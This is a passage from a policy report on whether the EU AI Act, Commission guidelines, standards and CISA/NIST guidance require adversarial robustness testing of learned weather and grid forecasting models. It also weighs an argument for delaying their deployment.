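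A provider could meet a loose reading of the requirement with a weak test. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a compliance checklist with a yes-or-no entry for reports of robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". A test with random noise would fit that description, but it can't replace a search for worst-case inputs.

The wording about attackers also leaves a gap. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a satellite operator has permission to supply its data, so a provider could argue that the duty doesn't cover falsified readings from that operator. A better interpretation is probably that permission to supply readings doesn't include permission to manipulate forecasts. The duties don't apply yet, so courts haven't had to decide this.

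They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), Annex III systems already in use by the first date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply.

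### Does weather forecasting count as critical infrastructure?

Annex III covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Weather forecasting is not on the list. The annex includes these components because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt society, and a missed hurricane warning could do the same. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list is exhaustive and that adding to it takes a further legal act.

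The guidelines interpret the category narrowly even for the sectors on the list. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure from risks of physical harm or damage, so systems that only inform people or improve efficiency don't qualify. A member state must also have identified the operator as critical under a separate EU directive. The examples in the table come from the guidelines and a companion web page, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

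| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand, where separate systems handle safety | No |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |
| Predicting the load on a communications network | No |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Linking real-time water levels to lock management for road traffic during floods | Yes |

The first two rows would leave out demand forecasts, which Chen and colleagues attacked in their Swiss simulations, causing load shedding. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but considers the link to harm too indirect. Its examples are also hard to reconcile. It treats a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if the system supports decisions about grid stability, but not if it detects them for a human operator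 to check.

According to the Commission, whether a system is a safety component also depends on whether a backup could prevent the harm. So a grid operator with a good backup may have no legal duty to test the model against adversarial inputs. That makes sense if the backup is independent of the model, but if the same false data reach both, the operator loses the protection that justified the exemption.

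A monitor that checks only for cyberattacks also falls outside the category, so Article 15 would not require its supplier to declare a detection power or false-alarm rate.

Weather models could still come under the Act because of how customers use them. When several AI systems together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats the combination as one system. If a water company built a learned rainfall model into its overflow predictor, the rainfall model would probably become part of a high-risk system. A public forecast that the company downloaded might count as separate, but the overflow predictor would still have to withstand false rainfall data. So a water company may have a legal reason to ask for test results that the weather service has no duty to produce.

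The Commission notes that AI outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk if it is part of a product covered by Annex I, such as radio equipment. A supplier of learned receivers would need to check separately whether its product is high-risk on this basis.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and still described them as drafts in September, so all of this could change. The guidelines don't bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

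### Standards and voluntary guidance

European standards are supposed to turn Article 15's general duties into specific ones. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, reports that they published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. A draft on cybersecurity was open for public comment in May 2026, according to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) on the law blog Data Protection Report. Anyone who wants the standard to require a stated budget and a worst-case test should ask for this before the text is final.

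The US cybersecurity agency CISA and other US agencies, with partners from six countries, give more practical advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a power station or a dam. A forecasting model in a data centre hardly fits that definition, but a utility that fed the forecast into its plant controls would have reason to follow the advice.

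CISA and its partners recommend several parts of the example file. They tell operators to:

- test the system away from live equipment first
- include adversarial inputs when they list possible threats
- have specialists attack the system regularly
- know how many false alarms to expect for each real one
- set thresholds for returning to a system without AI.

They don't call for a perturbation budget or a pass mark under attack. Their worked example is an AI system that predicts when a generator needs maintenance. Its targets are a 25% cut in downtime, a 15% cut in maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. False alarms must also be "rare", but the example doesn't give a number. An operator could meet all these targets with a model that nobody had tested against an attacker.

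The guidance is more useful on contracts, where CISA recommends that suppliers tell customers when they discover their AI can give improper advice. This would matter for weather models because many derive from a few public ones. Imgrund and colleagues reported their attack to GenCast's developers, but a centre that had fine-tuned a related model might hear of such a weakness only if its supplier had agreed to pass on the warning.

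The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. An operator can use it to describe the attacker it has in mind. The taxonomy is a voluntary vocabulary for all sectors and sets no limit that a model must meet. CISA lists documents from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, on basic cybersecurity requirements for AI and on the security of its data supply chain. An operator can make these binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract, along with the attacker, the attack budget and the results it wants to see.

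| Text | Does it bind? | Whom does it cover? | Does it require a worst-case test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | No, only measures against adversarial inputs "where appropriate" |
| Commission's draft guidelines | No | Anyone deciding whether a system is high-risk | No |
| European AI standards | No, but following them gives a presumption of compliance | Providers of AI systems | Not settled, because the cybersecurity standard is unfinished |
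| CISA's joint guidance | No | Operators of critical infrastructure who add AI to physical systems | No, though it recommends attack exercises |
| NIST's taxonomy | No | Anyone who develops, tests or manages AI | No |

An operator should check the current editions of its sector's standards and record which ones apply. In North America, the reliability organisation NERC enforces cybersecurity standards that mainly protect the high-voltage grid's control systems from intruders. The World Meteorological Organization sets standards for observing and exchanging weather data, while 3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance write specifications for mobile networks. Compliance with an access-control standard would be good evidence about who can alter the model's inputs, but not about how the model responds to altered inputs.

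### The argument for delaying deployment

In the April 2025 preprint of their paper, Imgrund and colleagues go further than any of these texts. They argue that weather services should delay large-scale deployment of learned models unless they can fully trust their data sources. The argument depends on five premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. Tiny changes to the input can make a leading learned model invent or hide extreme weather.
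2. Somebody who controls one satellite could make such changes.
3. Statistical monitoring would rarely detect them.
4. No other defence is good enough yet.
5. The expected harm from attacks outweighs the benefit of better and faster forecasts.

The first premise has good laboratory support, both from the original experiment and from the later tests by Ueyama and colleagues.

The second is much less certain, because the experiment bypassed data assimilation and gave the attacker the true state of the atmosphere. Imgrund and colleagues reply that their limit on the perturbation is conservative and that future models will take in observations directly. Their point about future models is a good reason to be careful with those models, but it isn't evidence that the attack would work at a centre that uses conventional data assimilation.

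The third premise is plausible for simple monitors, but uncertainty about the natural noise supports it more than the published detection rates do. Monitors that search for an attacker's likely patterns are still untested.

The fourth is partly right, since no weather model has certified robustness. But Imgrund and colleagues also reject running learned and physics-based models in parallel as a long-term solution. This asks too much of a defence, because a forecaster who sees a hurricane in only one of the two forecasts can start checking and preparing without knowing which one is right.

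The conclusion also requires fully trusted data, a condition that no weather service could meet. Imgrund and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could compromise even a trusted source without anyone noticing. Physics-based models use the same observations, so delaying the use of machine learning would protect the public only if physics-based models were harder to mislead. That is likely, but nobody has tested it with the same altered data.

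### The cost of waiting

The fifth premise depends on how much better the learned forecasts are. Imgrund and colleagues report that GenCast outperforms ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in everyday accuracy and in predicting extreme events, and that the latest learned models produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer. However, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology found that physics-based models are more dependable for record-breaking weather, so the gain is less certain for the most dangerous events.

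As a rough calculation, suppose a region has ten dangerous storms a year, and the physics-based model misses 20% of them while the learned model misses 15%. Switching to the learned model would prevent one missed storm every two years. If each attack hid one storm of average severity that the physics-based model would have caught, the switch would do more good than harm as long as attacks happened less than once every two years. But an attacker would choose which storm to hide. If that storm did ten times the average damage, the break-even point would be one attack in 20 years, and at 100 times the damage it would be one in 200 years.

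Nobody can estimate the frequency of attacks well enough to say which side of those limits a particular country is on. But a weather service can largely avoid the choice by running both models and having forecasters review every storm either predicts, although this produces more false alarms and raises computing costs.

The call for delay is also out of date. The preprint describes ECMWF and NOAA as preparing to adopt learned models, but both now have them in operation. Withdrawing these models now would make forecasts less accurate every day, and physics-based models still provide a check on them.

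The argument is stronger against the next steps, which are retiring the physics-based models and replacing data assimilation with a neural network. These steps would save a great deal of computing, so there will be budget pressure to take them, but they would also remove protections that services have today. A regulator could let a centre use the learned forecast but require it to keep its physics-based forecast until the learned system had passed tests like those in the example file.
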